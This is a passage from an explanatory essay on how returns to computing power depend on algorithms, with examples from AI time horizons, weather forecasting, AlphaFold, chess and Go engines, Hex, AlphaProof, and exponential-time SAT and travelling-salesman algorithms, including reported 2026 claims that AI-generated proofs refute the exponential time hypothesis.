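The same ambiguity affects measurements of AI in general. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a metric that shows consistent exponential improvement. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. It measures how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. But Gregory Lewis shows in *General capability* (2026) that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the percentage of tasks completed, doubling with about every 6 additional percentage points.

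Lewis suggests that this happens because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, he notes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI. He finds that hard to believe, and concludes that no existing scale measures general capability in equal units. He considers economic measures the least bad substitute, because they record something people care about. If he is right, the linear rise in Elo ratings and the steep rise in time horizons are both poor evidence of how large the returns to intelligence are.

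### Degrees, days and errors

Temperature forecasts avoid part of this difficulty, because a difference of one degree can affect their users' decisions. A power company plans for the demand that heating and cooling will create, and a farmer wants to harvest before the first frost. For these uses, an improvement of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power seems small. At that rate, cutting the average error of a three-day forecast from 3 °F to 2 °F would take a thousand times as much, and the atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances limits how far the trend can continue.

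But the same data look different when measured in days of warning. At the computing power where the fitted error is 3.0 °F for a three-day forecast, it is about 5.0 °F for a seven-day forecast, which is lower than the error of NOAA's three-day forecasts in 1972. Users therefore gained at least four days of warning in 45 years without losing accuracy. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, though this is the value of all forecasts together, not of the last degree of improvement in accuracy.

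Weather forecasting also shows that a fixed gain per tenfold increase in computing power does not indicate an exponential search. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how they affect one another. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions requires about eight times the computing power, which is polynomial growth. The model does not search a tree of candidates, yet its error still falls by a constant amount for each tenfold increase.

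Felten argues more directly for small benefits in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, where performance means the share of answers that are right. In his model, a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, so with an error rate e the average decision is worth R − e(R − W). A machine's error rate falls exponentially over the years, and people use the machine once it errs less often than they do. The average value then rises quickly and soon levels off. If people are wrong 5% of the time, a machine that is wrong 1% of the time delivers 80% of the possible improvement. Reducing its error rate to 0.1% raises this only to 98%.

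The model fits separate decisions, such as labelling photographs one by one, but fits poorly where many steps must all succeed. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This improvement is nearly worthless for single decisions, but it more than doubles the number of finished hundred-step tasks. Princeton CITP raises a similar possibility, that a better solution to one task may help with others and so multiply the benefit.

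### AlphaFold and the fitted line

All these calculations take the slope as given, but a slope describes the methods in use when it was measured. Protein folding shows how much this matters. The main test of programs that predict protein structures is CASP, an assessment held every two years. The organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have only just worked out, and three weeks to predict those structures, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes. The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of the protein's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions.

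The slope of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power comes from five entries, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, so it mixes the effect of more computing power with that of a new method. To separate the two, Thompson and colleagues also report an experiment by Rosetta@home, a project that runs protein-folding software on tens of thousands of computers around the world. The project kept its method fixed and calculated more candidate structures for each protein. According to the coefficients in the paper's appendix, each tenfold increase in computing power added 0.3 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins, 0.8 on intermediate ones and 0.6 on the easiest. (The accompanying text gives 3%, 8% and 6%, apparently an error by a factor of ten.) On the hardest proteins, more computing power without a change of method therefore added less than a twentieth of the 6.7 points.

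The methods changed quickly after 2014, as neural networks learned to predict which distant parts of a protein's chain touch. The precision of the best predictor of these contacts rose from 26.7% at the 2014 assessment to 74.4% at CASP13 in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. AlphaFold 1 came first at CASP13 on proteins that competitors had to model without a known structure to copy. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* describes its main component as a network with 21 million parameters, trained on roughly 29,000 proteins, that estimated the distances between parts of the chain.

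At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4, which is in the range of structures determined by experiment. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, while the next best entries scored below 60. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a lead of 20 points would take a thousandfold increase. At Rosetta's 0.3 points, it would take a factor of about 10^67, which no computer could supply. *Protein Structure Prediction* directly compares AlphaFold 2 with the Rosetta server on another similarity scale, from 0 to 1. On the 23 targets with no usable template, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and the Rosetta server 0.38.

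The new method used a lot of computing power. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, the computing power behind the entries rose about 29,000-fold between 2015 and 2021. But the Rosetta experiment suggests that the older method would have gained only a point or two from that increase. Someone who had measured the return on computing power only with the older method would have had no reason to expect AlphaFold 2.

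Progress in predicting the structures of single proteins has since nearly stopped. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 assessment, reports a small gain in accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost none between 2022 and 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3. Many predictions already seem to match the measured structures to within measurement error, so scores may have levelled off because they have almost no room left to rise.

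## How pruning and learned judgement shrink a search

AlphaFold 2 replaced a long simulation with trained prediction. Game-playing programs similarly came to need less search over several decades, and researchers have measured how much each improvement removed.

### Alpha-beta pruning on a small tree

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead and scores each position where it stops, with higher scores being better for the program. These positions are the leaves of the search tree. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, visits every leaf. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer and usually visits far fewer leaves.

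Suppose the program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Score the move guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 8 | 5 |
| B | 3, 7, 9 | 3 |
| C | 4, 6, 9 | 4 |

The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees a score of 5. It then looks at the first reply to B, which scores 3. The opponent could choose that reply, so B guarantees at most 3, and the program skips B's other two replies. The first reply to C scores 4, which is also below 5, so the program skips the rest of C. It chooses A after examining five of the nine leaves.

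In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. Once alpha reaches beta in a branch, one of the players has an alternative elsewhere that is at least as good, so the program stops searching that branch. Hsu explains in the lecture slides *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (2025) that a bound found near the top of the tree can cut off branches several levels below.

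The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examines B, then C, then A, and starts with the highest-scoring reply to each, it cannot skip any of the nine leaves.

### Perfect order and random order

In the best case, the program always looks at the strongest move first. With b moves at each step and a depth of d, the number of leaves it examines is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

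where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof, published in 1975.

Each power counts the leaves needed for one of two proofs. To prove that its best move guarantees a certain score, the program has to examine one move of its own at each turn and every possible reply, which takes b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To prove that no other move does better, it has to examine every move of its own and one good reply to each, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. The two proofs share one leaf, so the formula subtracts 1. For the small tree above, it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

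For a chess tree with b = 35 and d = 8, minimax examines 35^8 leaves, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering examines 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta can reach depth 15, nearly twice as deep, with almost exactly the work minimax needs for depth 8.

A program that knew the best move in advance would not need to search, so perfect ordering is only a limit. At the other extreme, the order of the moves carries no information. Pearl analysed this case in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, using trees with random scores at the leaves. Alpha-beta then reduces the branching factor from b to about 0.925 × b^0.747, which is about 13 for b = 35, and increases the reachable depth by about a third. Pearl also proved that, as such trees get deeper, no method that examines the leaves in a fixed order achieves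 a lower branching factor in the limit.

Chess programs do better than this by using knowledge of chess. Marsland describes two simple rules. A program tries captures first, since the best answer to a bad move is often a capture, and it gives priority to moves that have already refuted other moves elsewhere in the tree.

### Effective branching factors of chess programs

Even perfect move ordering leaves an effective branching factor of about √35, or 5.9. To go lower, a program has to skip moves without proof that they don't matter, a technique called forward pruning. In 1986 Marsland advised against most such methods because he considered them unreliable, though he saw every incentive to develop sound ones. Modern chess programs depend on forward pruning, searching unpromising moves less deeply or dropping them altogether.

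A user of the chess-programming forum TalkChess measured the result on 30 middlegame positions, in a thread called *Branching Factor of top engines*. With Houdini 3, then one of the strongest programs, each extra move of depth multiplied the number of positions searched by 1.86 on average. An anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* puts the factor at 1.35 to 1.7 for Stockfish, which has been among the strongest programs for more than a decade. The guide describes many of Stockfish's shortcuts as technically unsound but effective.

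| Search | Effective branching factor | Extra moves of depth per doubling of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, every move | 35 | 0.19 |
| Chess, alpha-beta with random order | about 13 | 0.27 |
| Chess, alpha-beta with perfect order | about 5.9 | 0.39 |
| Chinese chess programs, according to Hsu | about 3 | 0.63 |
| Houdini 3 | 1.86 | 1.1 |
| Stockfish, according to the *Comprehensive Guide* | 1.35 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

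The last two rows somewhat understate the programs' branching factors, because they record growth from one depth to the next, whereas the usual definition takes the d-th root of all the positions examined. Houdini 3 examined 226 million positions on average to reach depth 21, which gives 2.5. In the same thread, the programmer lucasart objected that the depth is only nominal, because a program that shortens most of its lines hasn't really searched 21 moves deep. Still, a blind search of 226 million positions would not complete its sixth move, and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would stop at about the tenth. Much of Houdini's depth beyond that comes from skipping moves on judgement.

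Better search is one reason a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer. But Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that old programs play far better on modern machines than on the machines of their time.

### Learned policy and learned value

A program that stops searching at some depth needs a reliable score for the position it has reached. In an example from Marsland, Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by giving up four pawns, one after another. A search eight moves deep may stop just before the queen falls, so the program scores the queen as saved. A deeper search would correct the error, but the computation needed grows exponentially with depth. A better score for the final position would correct it without searching any further.

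AlphaZero learned such scores by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards promising moves. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the search can stop long before the game ends.

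To choose a move, AlphaZero repeats one routine many times. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path. At each step down, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is its probability under the policy. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

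Suppose c is 1, the favourite move has a probability of 50% and keeps an average value of 0.3, and untried moves start with Q = 0. The search first tries a move with a probability of 10% after about 18 visits, and a move with a probability of 1% after about 1,000. It never permanently excludes a move, but it gives very few visits to moves that the policy rates as poor.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, against about 60 million for Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of the thinking time. AlphaZero's large network takes far more arithmetic to evaluate each position, so examining a thousandth as many positions per second did not reduce computation by the same factor. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and probably did more arithmetic in total than Stockfish.

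Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches in 2020. Stockfish 12 kept alpha-beta search but scored positions with a small neural network. They reported that it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. Scoring each position with the network took longer, but the more accurate scores more than made up for the lost speed.

### Chess without explicit search

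Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind removed the search altogether in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters on data from 10 million human games. Stockfish had scored about 15 billion pairs of a position and a legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

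The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, so the higher figure may partly reflect how people play online. The network also had weaknesses that a search would have fixed. It saw only the current board, so it could not detect when a repeated position was about to make the game a draw. In completely won positions, it sometimes switched between winning moves without finishing the game, and the researchers had to use Stockfish.

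A chess program that plays without explicit search may still look ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. On a set of difficult puzzles, they could predict the network's best move two turns later from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network still does a fixed amount of computation per position, however many lines of play branch out from that position.

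### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then tested networks on the largest board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training allowed about a fifteenfold cut in the computing power used during play, at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position.

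Jones had expected extra compute to help much more during play than during training, because a search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. But a program trains once and may play millions of games. Let T be the compute used for training and G the compute used for all later play. Ten times the training and a fifteenth of the search use 10T + G/15 instead of T + G, which is less once G exceeds about 9.6T. Heavy training therefore suits tasks that recur often in similar form, while search suits one-off problems.

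Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research institute Epoch AI compared several techniques, including some for language models, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). They estimated that using ten to a hundred times as much computing power to run a model can typically reduce the computing power needed to train it by about a factor of ten, though only within a limited range. Jones's figure of fifteen falls within their estimate of ten to a hundred.

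Jones also found that strength in Hex rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until play is nearly perfect. For comparison, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents based on language models, notes that independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in the number of attempts. If one player makes k random attempts, the other makes one, and the best attempt wins, the odds are k to 1 in favour of the first player, and multiplying the odds by ten adds 400 Elo points.

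So in Hex, a sophisticated learner gains only a little more from extra computing power than blind sampling does. Jones noticed the similarity and thought it might be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports significantly smaller gains from training computation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. A small gain from extra computing power is therefore poor evidence that a program searches blindly.

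### Guided search for mathematical proofs

A step in a Lean proof can introduce any formula that someone could write down, so the branching factor is unlimited, unlike in chess, where the rules fix the number of legal moves. Brute-force search therefore fails at the first step. Lean checks every finished proof, so a bad guess by the network wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong.

Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described a system of this kind, AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Its network proposes the next step and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's explores the proposals. One step can split a goal into several parts that all need proof, so the search has to focus on the hardest unproved part. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model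 had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days.

On the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days and used hundreds of TPU-days of computation, as the system trained itself further on variants of the problem. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

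More search alone improved AlphaProof's results modestly. When the researchers raised the search budget from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, a factor of 360, the share of past Olympiad problems it solved rose by about ten percentage points. Training on variants of the particular problem raised the share further. This resembles what a mathematician does with a hard question, and it makes the distinction between training and search less clear.

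Later systems needed less time. At the 2025 Olympiad, Harmonic's Aristotle, which also combines a network with tree search, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and reusable lemmas instead of searching step by step, also proved five. In December 2025 ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates within nine hours.

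Competition problems are easier to search than open questions because they all have short solutions that someone already knows. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together settled an open question, number 728 in a public collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Nat Sothanaphan, who translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, described it as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by AI working autonomously. One success among hundreds of listed problems is little evidence of how hard open questions typically are, but it shows that a search with an unlimited branching factor can still find something new.

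### What remains exponential

An effective branching factor of 1.86 is far lower than 35, but searching one move deeper still nearly doubles the work. In Hex, the computing power needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each cell added to the side of the board. Jones's program learned to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, learning to do so on a 19 × 19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years.

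How serious this growth is depends on how size is measured and on the goal. A Hex board with n cells has a side of √n, so sevenfold growth per unit of side is 7^√n, which is subexponential in the number of cells. Perfect play takes steeply more computing power as the board gets larger, but the relative increase needed to gain an advantage over a rival does not grow steeply. On every board Jones tested, a program with about twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two-thirds of the games, as long as both were still improving.

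Training also does some of the computation in advance. AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play, but 5,000 had generated its practice games over nine hours. The chess transformer plays without search, but one copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years of continuous running to produce its 15 billion training scores. Counting only the computation used at the moment of decision therefore overstates how much of the exponential computation has been eliminated. The same is true of people, whose quick judgements rest on years of practice.

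A search that skips moves on judgement can miss a good one. Alpha-beta pruning always returns the same answer as minimax at the same depth, but forward pruning and learned policies may not. Marsland gives the example of zugzwang, where every available move makes a player's position worse. Some forward pruning fails there because it assumes that the player to move can always improve their position.

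Learned judgement can fail on a larger scale. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played too badly to beat human amateurs. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large circular group of stones and then surround the group, which KataGo didn't recognise as a danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

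More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The attacker still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, because the search used the same faulty judgement to choose which positions to examine. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including extra training on the dangerous positions, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. Such positions rarely arise in ordinary games, so the flaw matters most against an opponent who looks for it.

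## Faster exponential-time algorithms

Researchers have made progress on many other search problems by finding algorithms whose running time is still exponential but has a smaller base, much as chess programs lowered their effective branching factor.

### What a smaller base is worth

Suppose an old method takes c^n steps and a new one takes d^n, with d smaller than c. With a budget of C steps, the old method reaches size log C / log c and the new one reaches log C / log d. The new limit is therefore larger by a factor of

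log c / log d

whatever the budget. Going from 2^n to 2^(n/2), for example, doubles the largest solvable n. Faster hardware, by contrast, adds only a fixed amount per doubling, though a smaller base makes that amount larger. The formula ignores constant factors and powers of n, which can decide which method is faster on small instances.

### 3-SAT by random walk and by forced values

An instance of 3-SAT has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three has to match. Brute-force search tries all 2^n assignments. Working through the clauses one at a time is slightly faster, because each clause excludes one of the eight ways to set its three variables. This search needs at most 7^(n/3) steps, or about 1.913^n, which raises the largest solvable n by only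 7%.

In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a much faster method that is hardly more complicated. The program sets every variable by tossing a coin. While any clause fails, it picks a failing one and flips one of its three variables at random. After about 3n flips without success, it starts again with new coin tosses.

When a clause fails, all three of its variables have the wrong value for that clause, and a solution must change at least one of them. Flipping one of the three at random therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of moving the assignment closer to a given solution. With those odds, a walk that starts k variables away from the solution reaches it with a probability of about (1/2)^k. The starting values are set by coin tosses, so each variable is wrong half the time, and each wrong variable halves the chance of success. On average, each variable multiplies that chance by 3/4, so one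 walk succeeds with a probability of about (3/4)^n, and the program needs about (4/3)^n walks. For 100 variables, that is about 3 trillion walks, compared with 10^30 possible assignments. The method never proves that a formula has no solution, but enough failed walks make a solution very unlikely.

PPSZ, named after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, is faster still. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) describes how it goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses already forces a variable's value, the program uses that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. When a formula has exactly one solution, the clauses force at least 61% of the values on average (2 − 2 ln 2). The program has to guess the rest, at most 39% on average, which takes about 2^(0.386n) attempts, or 1.307^n. The largest solvable n is therefore about 2.6 times (1/0.386)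 as large as with brute-force search.

Formulas with many solutions took longer to analyse. The bounds below come from *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (Hertli, 2011). The last column ignores powers of n.

| Year | Method | Steps needed | Largest n with 2^60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Brute-force search | 2^n | 60 |
| 1998 | PPSZ, first analysis | 1.3633^n | 134 |
| 1999 | Schöning's random walk | 1.33334^n | 144 |
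| 2004 | Both combined | 1.32373^n | 148 |
| 2011 | Modified PPSZ | 1.30704^n | 155 |

Progress on the base then almost stopped. In July 2026 Jiang and Cai lowered the proven base for the original PPSZ from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578, which allows about one extra variable per 20 million within the same time bound. They improved only the proof, so the program runs no faster. Some modified versions of PPSZ have slightly smaller bases.

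### Held and Karp's table of partial routes

Held and Karp's method for the travelling salesman problem avoids repeating work. Suppose the salesman has visited a certain set of cities and now stands in one of them. The best way to finish the tour doesn't depend on the order in which he visited the others, so the method keeps only the shortest route through that set to his current city.

For each set S of cities and each city j in S, the program records L(S, j), the length of the shortest route that leaves the starting city, visits every city in S once and ends at j. If S contains only j, this is the distance from the start. For larger sets,

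L(S, j) = the smallest value of L(S without j, i) + distance(i, j), over all other cities i in S.

The program fills in the table for sets of one city, then two, and so on. Once S contains every city except the start, the program adds the distance home from each possible last city and takes the smallest total. Building up answers from stored answers to smaller cases is called dynamic programming. For a set of ten cities with a given last city, the table holds one number in place of 9! = 362,880 possible orders.

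There are fewer than 2^n sets, each has fewer than n possible last cities, and each entry takes fewer than n comparisons, so the bound is n² × 2^n steps. For ten cities, this bound is hardly better than checking all 181,440 tours. For twenty, it is about 420 million steps, compared with 6 × 10^16 tours. Adding a twenty-first city multiplies the number of tours by 20 but the Held-Karp bound by only 2.2.

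Because the number of tours grows faster than any exponential, Held-Karp's advantage over brute-force search widens as more steps are available. With 10^18 steps, Held-Karp can solve problems with up to 48 cities, and brute-force search up to 20. With a million times as many steps, the limits rise to 67 cities for Held-Karp and 25 for brute-force search. Held-Karp may run out of memory first, since its full table for 30 cities has nearly 8 billion entries. The University of Waterloo guide describes its running-time guarantee for 100 cities as impossibly large for today's computers.

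### Smaller exponents

Some algorithms make the exponent much smaller than n. This is possible on a flat map because a short boundary can separate large regions. Suppose a program must colour n countries with three colours so that no neighbours match. Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan proved in the 1970s that removing at most about 2.8√n well-chosen countries leaves two groups that do not touch, each with at most two-thirds of the total. The program can try every colouring of the removed countries and, for each one, colour the two groups separately by the same method. The groups shrink at every stage, so the total exponent remains a constant times √n. The exact travelling salesman algorithm by de Berg and colleagues similarly relies on the fact that the shortest tour crosses a well-chosen boundary only about √n times.

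A large constant in the exponent can make a subexponential method slower than an exponential one on small inputs. With 2^60 steps, a method that takes 2^(5√n) steps can handle inputs up to n = 144, while a 1.307^n method for 3-SAT can handle up to n = 155. With 2^600 steps, the limits are 14,400 and about 1,550.

Other algorithms are exponential only in some quantity that may be small even when the instance is large. Suppose an organiser has a guest list of 10,000 people, some pairs of whom refuse to meet, and wants to know whether dropping 20 guests would remove every conflict. There are about 4 × 10^61 ways to choose 20 people from the list. But at least one guest in each conflicting pair must be dropped, so a program can pick a conflict, try dropping each of the two guests, and repeat, abandoning a branch if conflicts remain after 20 removals. It examines at most 2^20 branches, or about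 a million. Doubling the computing power lets the program handle only one more removal, or a list roughly twice as long. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover. For many other network problems, the small quantity is treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree.

### Quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find one suitable candidate among N with about √N checks, even without any information about where to look. This reduces 2^n steps to 2^(n/2), which doubles the largest solvable n. A quantum computer can speed up Schöning's random walks in the same way, from (4/3)^n steps to about 1.155^n. The largest solvable n is then 4.8 times as large as with ordinary brute-force search.

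The speedup from quantum search also depends on how long each step takes. At n = 40, taking the square root cuts the number of steps by a factor of about a million, so a quantum computer whose steps were a million times slower would be no faster than an ordinary one. A better algorithm on an ordinary computer can also beat quantum search. Searching through all tours of 30 cities would take a quantum computer more than 10^15 steps, whereas Held-Karp takes about 10^12 on an ordinary computer.

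Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than √N on a blind search. Some quantum algorithms, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, are exponentially faster than the best known ordinary methods, but they use special structure in the problem. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2008 that such speedups always need structure, when speed is measured by the number of times the computer consults its input. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The company published a version for checking in Lean, but the proof had not yet been peer reviewed.

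### The exponential time hypothesis as a cap

If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, then for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in 2^(δn) steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the formula's length. For a fixed number of steps, the largest solvable n would then be at most about 1/δ times the brute-force limit.

ETH does not specify the size of δ. PPSZ already has an exponent of 0.386n. If δ were 0.1, future algorithms could still solve instances with almost four times as many variables as PPSZ can in the same time, and if δ were 0.01, nearly forty times as many. ETH is also compatible with the 2^(√n) methods on flat maps, methods that rely on a small parameter, and fast solutions to typical instances.

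The two AI-generated disproofs announced in October would remove even this cap. OpenAI's algorithm counts a formula's solutions using only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. If the number of clauses is proportional to n, it solves 3-SAT in 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps, where O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Anthropic's bound is slightly weaker, and the company also checked its proof with Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the checked version of OpenAI's proof establishes a somewhat weaker bound than its paper does, but still refutes ETH.

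A Lean check cannot show that the formal definitions describe the intended problem, as Voss (2026) notes in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who are leading the review, wrote that their involvement should not count as certification, Enter.co reports. Their verdict was still pending on 7 November, according to the news site ShiftDelete.Net (*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, 2026). Some specialists already treat ETH as refuted, including Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), who extend the saving to a much wider class of computations in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*.

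Even if the disproofs are correct, doubling computing power would still add only a few variables to the largest problem that can be solved. Leaving aside the unspecified constant, a method that takes 2^(n/√log n) steps gains between four and five variables per doubling at n = 1 million, and between six and seven at n = 1 trillion. The gain per doubling grows with n, but extremely slowly.

Even this is impractical because of the constants involved. Voss reports that Anthropic estimates its algorithm is faster than brute-force search only above 10^10,000 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines a related task, counting how many assignments satisfy each possible number of clauses. It lowers the point at which the new method becomes faster from 2^68,364 clauses to about 2^1,016, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in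 the observable universe.

The disproofs also don't obviously help with every hard problem. They would give subexponential algorithms for vertex cover, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds an obstacle when the parts of a solution have to be connected. The natural way to encode this requirement uses about n log n true-or-false variables, and the extra variables cancel the saving. The same obstacle may apply to the travelling salesman problem, because a tour also has to be connected.

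Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. This rules out running times of 2^(√n) and even 2^(n^0.99). The hypothesis still allows the gain per doubling to keep rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. They also show that the usual way of deriving limits for other problems from 3-SAT still works under this hypothesis.

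### Old solvers on new machines

Worst-case bounds show little about how fast practical solvers have improved. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) measured that progress by running three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 logic problems, many taken from past competitions.

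The new solvers on the old machine solved 106, 98 and 77 problems. The old solvers on the new machine solved 93, 76 and 71. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group succeeded, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They also ran the other two combinations:

| Average number solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
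|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware allowed the old solvers to solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. The measured return on hardware therefore depends heavily on the software, as it did in protein folding.

All six solvers use clause learning. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination in the rest of the search. Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. His plain backtracking solver, which undoes its last choice when it gets stuck, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The plain solver solved 45 on the new computer when the formulas were simplified beforehand,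 so clause learning was not the only technique that made faster hardware useful.

Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that a different collection of problems might have given a different result. Developers had often tuned their solvers on this collection, which may have favoured the newer ones. On the other hand, some modern solvers seem to perform poorly on old machines because their developers designed them for modern hardware. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, was the weakest of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer.

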